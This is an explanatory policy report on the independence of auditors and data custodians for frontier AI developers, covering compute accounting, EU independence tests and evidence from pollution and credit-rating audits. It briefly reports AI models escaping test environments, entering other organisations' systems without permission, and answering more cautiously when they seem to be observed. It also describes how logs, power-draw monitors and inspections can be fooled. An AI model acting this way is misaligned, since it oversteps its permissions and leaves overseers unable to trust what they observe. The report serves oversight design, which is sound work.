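# Independence of auditors and data custodians in AI safety and compute auditing

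## What auditors and data custodians of AI companies do

In an AI safety audit, an outside auditor checks whether an AI developer keeps its promises and follows the rules that apply to it. The auditor compares the company's claims or conduct with a stated standard and reports the result. Auditors work mostly from records, such as test results, computer logs, chip inventories and meeting minutes, and rarely watch events as they happen. The data custodian stores those records and controls who can read or change them. AI companies currently tend to pick their own auditors, often pay them, and keep most of the records themselves. People disagree about how much of this the law should allow.

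The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators have instead used compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, often measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The threshold in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. California and New York use the same threshold and the EU uses a tenth of it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶. A developer's own records of its training runs therefore help determine whether these laws apply to it.

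Outside auditing of AI companies became a pressing issue in 2026. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their environments during testing, and Anthropic counted four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In July Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In September the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside assessment. Those companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

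### What a safety audit examines

Most outside checks so far have focused on the models. Testers give a model tasks to find out whether it can, for example, write working code for a cyberattack or help somebody make a dangerous substance. They also test its safeguards, such as the filters that block certain requests. Good access lets testers switch those filters off, which is the only way to see how bad things would get if the filters failed.

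Auditors assess security separately, because a developer can defend its public product well and still leave its model's weights exposed. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model without its safeguards. Auditors also examine who may approve a release and whether the company followed its own rules the last time. They read release checklists and decision logs, and they interview staff to learn how far practice differs from the written record.

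Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should cover all of this together, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but never learn of a riskier internal version with wider permissions. Or the company might give the same model a new tool a week after the tests, which changes what it can do. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early overview of the field by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, added audits of training design, in which auditors review a planned training run before it starts, when the company can still change the data or the amount of compute.

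How much an auditor learns depends on access, and documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Krywko also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity, and found that they tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but they are a reason to want logs of ordinary use as well as test results. The company normally holds those logs.

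Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor works from | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, company statements, some interviews | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals, samples of training logs, compute allocation and decision records | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
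| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, detailed compute accounts, continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Wholly new evasion techniques |

In January 2026 they judged that only the first level was achievable immediately and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for a first-level audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The last column matters most for independence because, at the two cheaper levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. A developer determined to hide something could therefore pass even if the auditor did every step properly.

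### What a compute audit examines

A compute audit starts by establishing how many AI chips the company owns or rents, where they are, and what they have been used for.

The nearest working model for the first two of these is export control, the US rules on who may receive advanced chips abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could trace a random sample of chips through purchase orders, shipping papers and warehouse logs. An inspector can then visit the data centre and compare serial numbers and inventory records with what the company reported to the government.

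Establishing what the chips did is harder. The usual idea is compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out as a subtraction: add up all the uses that the operator has declared and somebody has verified, take the sum away from what the chips could have done in total, and see whether enough is left over for a forbidden training run. The total is simple arithmetic:

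total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, has 100,000 chips that can each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, or about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year in total. A training run at the 10²⁶ threshold would use about 8% of that, or 29 days of the whole fleet's time. So an auditor who wants to rule out one undisclosed run of that size must account for about 92% of the fleet's capacity for the year, including idle time.

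Honestly reported figures can be off by more than that. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the same work gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the hardware performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An auditor could try to confirm a declared run by repeating random segments of it and comparing the results, a check that Baker and colleagues discuss in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). But Brundage and colleagues concede that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that at the lower assurance levels auditors will probably have to take a company's compute figures on trust.

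### Reviewers, evaluators, auditors and inspectors

People use "audit" loosely for at least four activities, and the independence problem differs among them.

A company's own staff carry out internal review. They know the systems best and can see nearly everything, but they may face pressure from colleagues and managers. Apollo Research warned that internal auditors may go easy on a project to avoid being seen as slowing it down. The White House accord includes an internal checking team in addition to outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues do not regard internal audit alone as independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

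An evaluator is an outside party that tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, with or without a formal audit standard. Most third-party work on AI today is evaluation of this kind. Evaluators usually get the same access as ordinary customers, and those who get more usually negotiate it in confidential contracts with the developer.

A formal audit needs a standard that the company can fail to meet. A team that reports it could not get a model to help with a cyberattack has done an evaluation. If the team also establishes that the company's policy required such a test before release, and that the company ran it and acted on the result, it has begun to audit. One firm may do both, and the accord's request for an "auditor or evaluator" suggests that either would do. The choice matters to the public because even an excellent evaluation may not show whether the company broke its rules.

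In government inspection, public officials do the auditing. In the United States, they inspect AI models mostly by invitation. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government institutes in Britain and the US found problems that developers fixed before release. But they want private firms to do most auditing under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. That worry is reasonable, although several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from such a system.

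### What a data custodian does

Tarn might keep its own records, or the custodian might be the cloud company that rents it chips, a specialist storage firm or a public agency. The custodian has to keep the records complete, prevent people from changing them unnoticed, and give the right people access. If Tarn is its own custodian, it controls the evidence that auditors use to examine it.

Developers have reason to restrict access to their files, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. The Illinois General Assembly accepted this when it made audits compulsory, and it let developers require auditors to read material on the developer's premises and restrict notes and copies. If a developer uses these powers fully, the auditor has no copy of the evidence to compare with a later version.

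An honest auditor can approve false logs. Suppose someone at Tarn relabels a month of training in the logs as customer traffic. The auditor adds up the entries, finds that they match the fleet's capacity, and signs off. Her arithmetic is right, and choosing a more independent auditor would not by itself have prevented the error.

Altered records are often worse than missing ones because they can be harder to notice. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the pattern of electric current a chip draws during permitted work and raises an alarm when the current deviates from it. When idle periods were left out of the reference recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, which made the gap obvious. But when an operator secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal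 and raise no alarm when it happened later.

The contrast probably also applies to paper records and logs, but a gap is conspicuous only to someone who knows what should be there. If Tarn never declares a data centre, nothing in the inventory will show that it is missing. Avellar and Grunewald make the related point that inspectors can confirm the right chips are on site only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

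Physical inspections can also be fooled. A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro alleges a scheme in which inspectors were shown non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already sent to China. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a list would have found a match. Avellar and Grunewald advise checking that the equipment runs.

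### Five questions about one developer

Suppose that Tarn has finished a new model and needs an audit. Five questions decide how far an outsider can rely on the result.

- Who chooses the checker? Tarn might interview several firms and hire the one with the gentlest past reports. A regulator could make the appointment instead, or let Tarn pick from a list.

- Who pays? Tarn can promise a fee that does not depend on the findings, and the auditor may still want next year's contract. Access can work in the same way as money. Evaluators have told the California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they watch what they say so that companies will readmit them, by her account in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

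- Who holds the records? A regulator could appoint the auditor and cover the whole bill, and the auditor would still be reading logs that Tarn can edit. A separate custodian would remove some of that control, provided that Tarn did not also choose the custodian and supply it with false entries.

- Who approves the checker? Without a licence or an accreditation scheme, Tarn decides for itself whether a firm is competent. The White House accord leaves this open: it names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

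- Who sees the result? Tarn's board may get the full report while the public gets a summary and a redacted copy, with Tarn choosing the redactions within legal limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside his company and publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she expects such redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

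## When an auditor or custodian counts as independent

The White House accord calls for independent assessment but does not define independence. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but others in the field describe the same gap. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on interviews with professional AI evaluators, reports that the field has no shared definition of independence or of a conflict of interest, and that many evaluators do business with the companies they might evaluate. One interviewee, Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that being a purely independent evaluator is currently "nearly impossible."

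### Four kinds of independence

An auditor has independence of ownership if the company it checks holds no stake in it and has no say in how it is run. It has independence of income if it could survive losing that company's business. Independence of persons depends on whether the people who manage the auditor and do the work used to work for the company, own its shares, hope for a job there or are married to someone who works there. Independence of judgment means that these people follow the evidence and report what they find, even when it is unwelcome.

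An auditor can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose five engineers own an evaluation firm outright and Tarn, the hypothetical developer, is its only client. Tarn has no stake in the firm but could put it out of business by leaving. A much bigger firm might not depend on Tarn's business but still send a lead auditor whose husband runs Tarn's security team. A third firm might have no such ties but have helped design the controls it is now checking, which is one of Desai's examples.

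Someone with a financial stake in a company can still judge it independently. A former Tarn engineer who still owns Tarn shares, for example, might write the most accurate and damaging report on the company. But outsiders would have no good way of knowing that her judgment was independent.

The public ultimately cares about judgment, which is the hardest of the four to observe. Regulators can look up shareholdings, turnover and employment histories, so they write rules about those and hope that good judgment follows. These rules will sometimes exclude honest auditors and admit others who are easily influenced.

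### The tobacco test

The European Commission wrote an unusually exact test of independence for cigarettes. The EU tracks tobacco products through the supply chain by means of a unique code on each pack. Outside firms issue the codes, store the tracking data and supply devices that guard against tampering. Article 35 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2017) sets the conditions on which these firms and their subcontractors count as independent. It therefore covers data custodians, though it does not mention auditors. In the wording of January 2020, the conditions were these:

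- The tobacco industry must not control the firm, directly or indirectly, and officials have to consider even a minority shareholding.
- The firm counts as financially independent if it earned less than 10% of its worldwide turnover from goods and services supplied to the tobacco sector over the two calendar years before it took up the work. In each later year the share may not exceed 20%.
- The firm's managers and board members must have taken no part in tobacco company structures for the last five years. They must also act independently of any interest linked to the industry, including shares, private pensions, and interests that their partners, parents or children hold.
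- Public authorities and bodies governed by public law are presumed independent, and so are their subcontractors.

The Commission has amended the regulation since, for instance through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/448* (2023).

A firm below the 10% figure is presumed independent, but a firm at 12% might still be able to prove its independence in some other way. The 20% figure is a limit. It is probably higher because a storage firm paid by tobacco companies earns more from the industry as soon as it starts work. Both figures measure dependence on the whole industry, so a firm with ten tobacco clients, each bringing in 6% of its turnover, would be far over the limit even though it could afford to lose any one of them.

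Article 35 covers judgment in much less detail. Firms must act impartially and tell the authorities about any threats or attempts at undue influence.

Enforcement relies heavily on self-reporting. On the Cyprus Ministry of Finance's *Declaration of legal and financial independence for providers of anti-tampering devices*, a company signs a statement that it meets all three independence criteria (control, finance and conflicts of interest) and acknowledges that officials may verify this. Enforcement can also be slow. A firm must report a change that threatens its independence only after the change has lasted two calendar years, and the authorities then have until the end of the calendar year after the report to fix the problem. A storage firm that broke the 20% limit in January could therefore hold the data for four years before the deadline arrived. Officials may ask for yearly declarations,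 which could expose the problem sooner. Britain kept the criteria when it left the EU, but its version of the European Commission's regulation drops the provisions on yearly declarations, the deadline for action and the periodic review.

### Safeguards for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for AI auditors that address some of the same issues, with fewer numbers. They say lead auditors should own no direct equity in the company they audit, but other team members may own some if they disclose it. They allow this because many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They don't settle how to treat indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes a developer's stock.

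They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, but do not say how long these should last. If a long period would rule out too many people, they suggest that somebody who has recently left a developer could work on an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that a lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. To address this, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

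Under their rule on other services, an audit firm should keep its auditing strictly apart from work such as consulting, so that it does not check its own advice. Article 35 has no such rule and simply counts consulting for the industry toward the turnover figure.

Brundage and colleagues assess an auditor's financial independence by how much of its income comes from a single client. Other professions typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher threshold, and a simple calculation supports this. Even if an auditor worked for all six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each, with no other clients, each company would supply 16.7% of its income, which is above both benchmarks.

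The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets an independence test for the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate general-purpose AI models. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must take into account any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The regulation sets no income percentage, and none of these ties disqualifies an expert automatically. The Commission can therefore appoint a scarce specialist who has such ties, but evaluators will find it hard to know in advance whether they qualify.

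### Four hard cases

Applying Article 35 to AI means replacing "tobacco industry" with "AI developers" throughout. The verdicts below are inferences from the wording, which a regulator might read differently.

| Body | Article 35, applied to AI | Safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluator with 60% of its income from AI developers | Fails on income | Can pass if no single developer pays too large a share |
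| Large accounting firm with 1% | Passes on income; board members' investments may be a problem | Passes on income; must keep consulting separate |
| Non-profit staffed by former developer employees | Can pass if its managers came from elsewhere | Recent leavers can help in narrow roles but should not lead |
| Government institute | Presumed independent | No presumption; must be free of political influence |

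Suppose the specialist evaluator earns €10 million a year, €6 million of it from AI developers. To reduce the developers' share to 20% without giving up any of their work, it would need €24 million from other sources, six times what it has now. To get below 10%, it would need more than €54 million. It could also reach 20% by keeping its €4 million of other income and cutting its work for developers to €1 million, but then it would hardly be a specialist any more.

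A strict income test has a serious problem in this field, because the companies that need frontier models tested are the ones that build them. A firm that mainly tests these models will earn most of its income from their developers unless somebody else pays. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluators and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, with roughly 21–50 staff at the evaluator METR and 15–20 at Apollo Research, another evaluator. Philanthropy pays for part of this work, so some evaluators might pass, but a 20% limit would be hardest to meet for firms whose main business is selling this expertise.

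A specialist auditor would more easily meet the safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If six developers each supplied a tenth of its income, it would be at the lower benchmark for income from a single client and well under the higher one. But competing developers may all prefer a lenient auditor, and a firm that is harsh with one could lose work from the others. The tobacco test accounts for this risk, unlike the single-client measure.

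The accounting firm easily passes the income test, but that result is a little misleading. One per cent of a €50 billion turnover is €500 million, and the partner who runs the AI practice may depend on that income for her career even if the firm as a whole does not. The firm might also advise Tarn on its safety controls and then audit them. Article 35 would permit this as long as the total stayed small, but Brundage and colleagues would not.

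The 1% also depends on which customers count as AI developers. Google and Amazon buy many services unrelated to AI, and if the regulator counted all of those, the share could be much larger. Investments raise a similar difficulty. A director can easily avoid tobacco shares, but many frontier AI companies are in the stock indices that ordinary pension funds track, so Article 35, read literally, might disqualify a director because of her pension.

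A company's structure can matter as much as its conduct. Article 35 refers to the turnover of "the undertaking or the group of undertakings", which seems to allow officials to consider the whole group's turnover. If a group with €1 billion in turnover and no AI clients bought the specialist evaluator, the share of income from developers would fall from 60% to 0.6%. But the same people would be testing the same clients' models, and their unit would still depend on those clients.

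AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote AI auditing, resembles the non-profit in the third case in some ways. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years there, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does not plan to sell audits, though it is preparing some pilots. Its donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage adds in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies most of its funding, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credits to use their models.

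Article 35's income test would probably not count donations or free credits, because it covers only turnover from goods and services that the firm supplies to the industry. A non-profit funded entirely by gifts from developers' staff could therefore report an industry share of zero. The article's five-year rule applies only to managers and board members. If ordinary employment counts as taking part in company structures, a founder with Brundage's history could not run a custodian until October 2029. But a non-profit with an outsider in charge could have hired all its testers from Tarn last month.

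The article would also conflict with the subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Subcontractors have to meet the same criteria, and a self-employed expert presumably counts as her own manager. A recent Tarn engineer could therefore join the non-profit as an employee but not as a freelancer with a narrow task. The AI proposal handles this correctly, because ties matter most for the people who see and interpret the evidence.

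Article 35 treats government institutes the most leniently, and it is far from clear that they deserve this in AI. A public body does not need a developer's fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or may be their customer, and institute staff can leave for jobs with developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. The presumption also covers a public body's subcontractors, so our 60% specialist, too dependent to qualify alone, could apparently qualify as the institute's subcontractor.

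### Whether specialists could meet a strict test later

One answer to the specialist's problem is to find other funding. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends non-profit auditors funded by a mix of companies, governments and outside donors, with no single funder indispensable and no board seats for companies. That would address ownership and dependence on any one client, but it would satisfy a limit on income from the whole industry only if governments and donors paid for most of the work.

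AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of the cost. It sought $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a field of 300 people would cost around $140 million a year, and a 20% limit would require about $110 million of that to come from outside the industry. Auditors who run large tests might cost more. Governments could afford this, and the British budget suggests that at least one is willing to spend on that scale, but small evaluators can't raise that much by looking harder for customers. They could sell services to banks or hospitals instead, but they would then spend less time on frontier models.

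Donors can themselves have ties to AI companies, as AVERI's donor list shows. If an auditor has twenty donors who all work for AI companies, its funding is spread across many people but still comes from a single industry.

Independence rules can also start loose and tighten over time. Uuk (2026) proposed this for the Commission's AI evaluators in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Until 2 August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer if they had no current ties to one. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. Ties between one and three years old would count only if they were with the company under evaluation, and even then might not disqualify the expert.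 Both before and after that date, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for a provider.

The rules Uuk proposes for the later phase would still be mild by the standards of other fields. He notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five. By August 2028, someone who left a developer in October 2024 would face no restriction under his scheme, but a five-year rule would restrict them for more than another year.

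Phasing in looks workable for independence of persons, because ties to a developer weaken with time. An engineer who leaves Tarn in 2026 and stays away will have been gone for two years by 2028. But it is hard to keep her from going back. Kahn reports that developers often lure away people with auditing skills by making lucrative offers, and a 12-month ban on returning might deter some experts from becoming evaluators. Uuk wants public money for training and for independent evaluation organisations, which would help. Without such support, the Commission could reach August 2028 with much the same shortage.

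Phasing in the income limit requires a plan for replacing the money that firms earn from developers. A firm that earns 60% of its income from developers this year will probably still earn about 60% from them in two years unless somebody else starts paying. Phasing in cooling-off periods, by contrast, is mostly a matter of waiting.

The Commission adopted neither half of Uuk's timetable, but it did add the declaration of interests that he had found missing from the draft. Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard and excludes nobody, but *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of published evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. A reader who has this information can discount the findings, though it is hard to know by how much.

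For the next few years, a sensible rule would probably be strict about ownership, lead auditors' shareholdings and consulting, since a specialist can comply with all three without losing its expertise. A limit on income from the whole industry would be better left until other funding can replace developers' fees.

### Who chooses among the independent

Suppose three firms meet every criterion. They have no ties to Tarn and are honest, but they differ in how they read evidence. If a month of training logs is missing, one firm treats it as a failure, another reports it as a weakness, and the third accepts a written explanation. Each can defend its approach in good faith. If Tarn chooses among them and knows their habits, it can hire the third without breaking any rule about ownership, income or people.

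A test of independence can leave open who chooses the firm. In the tobacco system, Article 35 applies the same criteria to storage providers and code issuers, whoever chooses them. Each tobacco manufacturer signs its own contract with an independent storage provider, according to the rules on those contracts from the European Commission (2017). Under the regulation's *Common provisions* (2017), each member state appoints the firm that issues the codes and must ensure that it stays independent.

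Under its AI rules, the Commission selects evaluators through an open call or another public procedure, or directly from its scientific panel of 60 experts, whose appointment Agence Europe reported in *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). A developer can object to an expert and give its reasons, but it cannot pick a replacement. An evaluator who hopes for more of this work has to think about what the Commission wants. The regulation appears to allow for that too, because the Commission must consider earlier appointments it has made when it judges whether an expert is independent of AI providers.

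## Does choosing your own auditor bias the audit?

Tarn's freedom to choose among three honest firms matters only if it changes what the audits report. Critics of self-selection, the regulated company's freedom to choose its own auditor, think that it does. Their argument rests on four premises:

- Auditors want repeat business.
- Companies can tell lenient auditors from strict ones.
- Companies can switch auditors.
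- Reputation, liability and the threat of losing a licence are too weak to offset the other three.

If all four are true, audits will tend to become more lenient. An auditor who wants to keep a client may soften a finding, perhaps without quite admitting it to herself. Or the company may hire the most lenient of the honest firms, which then grows while stricter firms lose work. Evidence that auditors are honest would therefore answer only part of the argument.

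### A toy example

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor earns $1 million a year from Tarn and could keep the contract for another five years. It has just found a serious fault. If it reports the fault, Tarn will hire another auditor. If it passes Tarn anyway, it keeps the contract but faces a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty for the false pass.

value of keeping the contract = 5 × $1 million = $5 million

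expected penalty = 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

On average, the false pass leaves the auditor $4 million better off. The auditor may own no Tarn shares and employ nobody who ever worked there, and the sum comes out the same. Several changes would reverse it:

| What changes | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5m | $1m | False pass |
| Chance of a penalty rises to 30% | $5m | $6m | Truth |
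| Penalty rises to $120m | $5m | $6m | Truth |
| Only 15% of the fee is profit | $0.75m | $1m | Truth |
| Somebody else decides on renewal and ignores the verdict | $0 | $1m | Truth |

With everything else unchanged, the break-even points are a 25% chance of a penalty or a penalty of $100 million. A fine adds little deterrence once it exceeds what the firm owns, and a firm with $10 million in assets can't lose $100 million. This limits the value of raising the penalty, even though that looks easier because a legislature can do it in one line. Taking the renewal decision away from Tarn works even if the chance of a penalty is tiny, because the auditor then gains nothing by pleasing Tarn, unless Tarn offers a bribe or a job.

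As the row on profit shows, how much an auditor loses when Tarn dismisses it depends heavily on its other options. A firm with a queue of clients loses little because it can move its staff to the next one, while a firm that has built a team around Tarn's systems may lose nearly the whole fee for a while.

The example assumes that one false pass secures all five years of fees. If the fault persists and the auditor has to hide it every year, with a fresh 5% risk each time, then each year brings $1 million in fees and $1 million in expected penalties, and the advantage of a false pass disappears. Delaying the penalty makes a false pass more attractive, because an auditor who discounts future money at 7% a year will treat a penalty ten years away as about half as large.

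So being chosen by those they audit gives auditors a reason to be lenient only under some conditions. Whether real markets meet those conditions is an empirical question.

### The Gujarat experiment

The most informative test comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

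The system had serious safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

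Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

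- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

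Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with fresh measurements under both systems.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. About 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because a very low reading might attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

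The new rules cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. At these plants, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Truthful AI audits, too, may change little unless somebody acts on them.

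Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to them than at a plant that had hired them. So the false reports did not come only from plants seeking out bad firms, because the terms of the work also affected what ordinary firms reported.

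### What the experiment leaves open about choice

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, the source and size of the fee, the checking and the bonuses together, and they say they cannot separate the effects. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems and their lessons for AI, cites the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them. The experiment supports that claim only if the other three changes had no effect, which is unlikely.

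Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some clues about the separate parts. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. After the colleges back-checked plants under the old rules, the auditors concerned became more accurate, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Both comparisons suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy do some good even where companies choose their own auditors.

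Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. While plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business, so back-checks alone give an auditor only a weak reason to be strict. If nobody checks the audits, a plant can bribe an assigned auditor. This seems right, but it is reasoning about incentives, not a result of the experiment. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would have to give every auditor the same fee and the same risk of a back-check, and let only half the plants pick their auditor.

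How far this lesson applies to AI depends on what auditors measure. A second team can resample the same outlet ten days later with the same equipment. Similarly, for some AI audit work, another evaluator can rerun the same tests on the same version of a model. It is much harder to back-check a judgment that a developer's risk management is adequate, because two honest auditors could disagree about it.

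The Gujarat study also had more than 13,000 reported readings, enough to show a suspicious cluster just below the legal limit. If half a dozen frontier developers each have one audit a year, there will be too few results to show such a pattern, and a regulator will have to find false passes one at a time. But the failure of Gujarat's safeguards is still relevant to AI. Auditors there misreported on a large scale even though certification, limits on tenure and the threat of disqualification were all in place.

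### When more business is at stake

The AI market is structured more like the market for credit ratings, in which agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the crash of 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. According to Scholl, an independent policy analyst, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, when an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top AAA rating, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. Scholl offers this as a warning about AI auditors but gives no data for it.

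Duflo and colleagues describe two 2011 studies that supply some evidence from credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and compared the team that rated these securities, which had business interests to consider, with an internal surveillance team. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

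Neither study observed a bank shopping for a rating, but both support the premise about repeat business. Two agencies may differ for many innocent reasons, such as their methods, but there is no obvious reason a difference in method would grow with the amount of business at stake. Griffin and Tang's comparison also suggests that commercial pressure can affect one part of a firm but not another. An AI auditor might therefore benefit from separating the people who win contracts from those who write findings.

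Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to behave better in a market with few of them, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. They add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets. Frontier AI is likely to be at least as concentrated, so in this respect credit ratings are a better guide to it than Gujarat, where dozens of small firms audited hundreds of plants.

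Studies of factory audits help to separate the effect of paying an auditor from the effect of choosing one. Clothing, toy and electronics brands commission these audits to learn whether their suppliers obey rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Each factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory over time.

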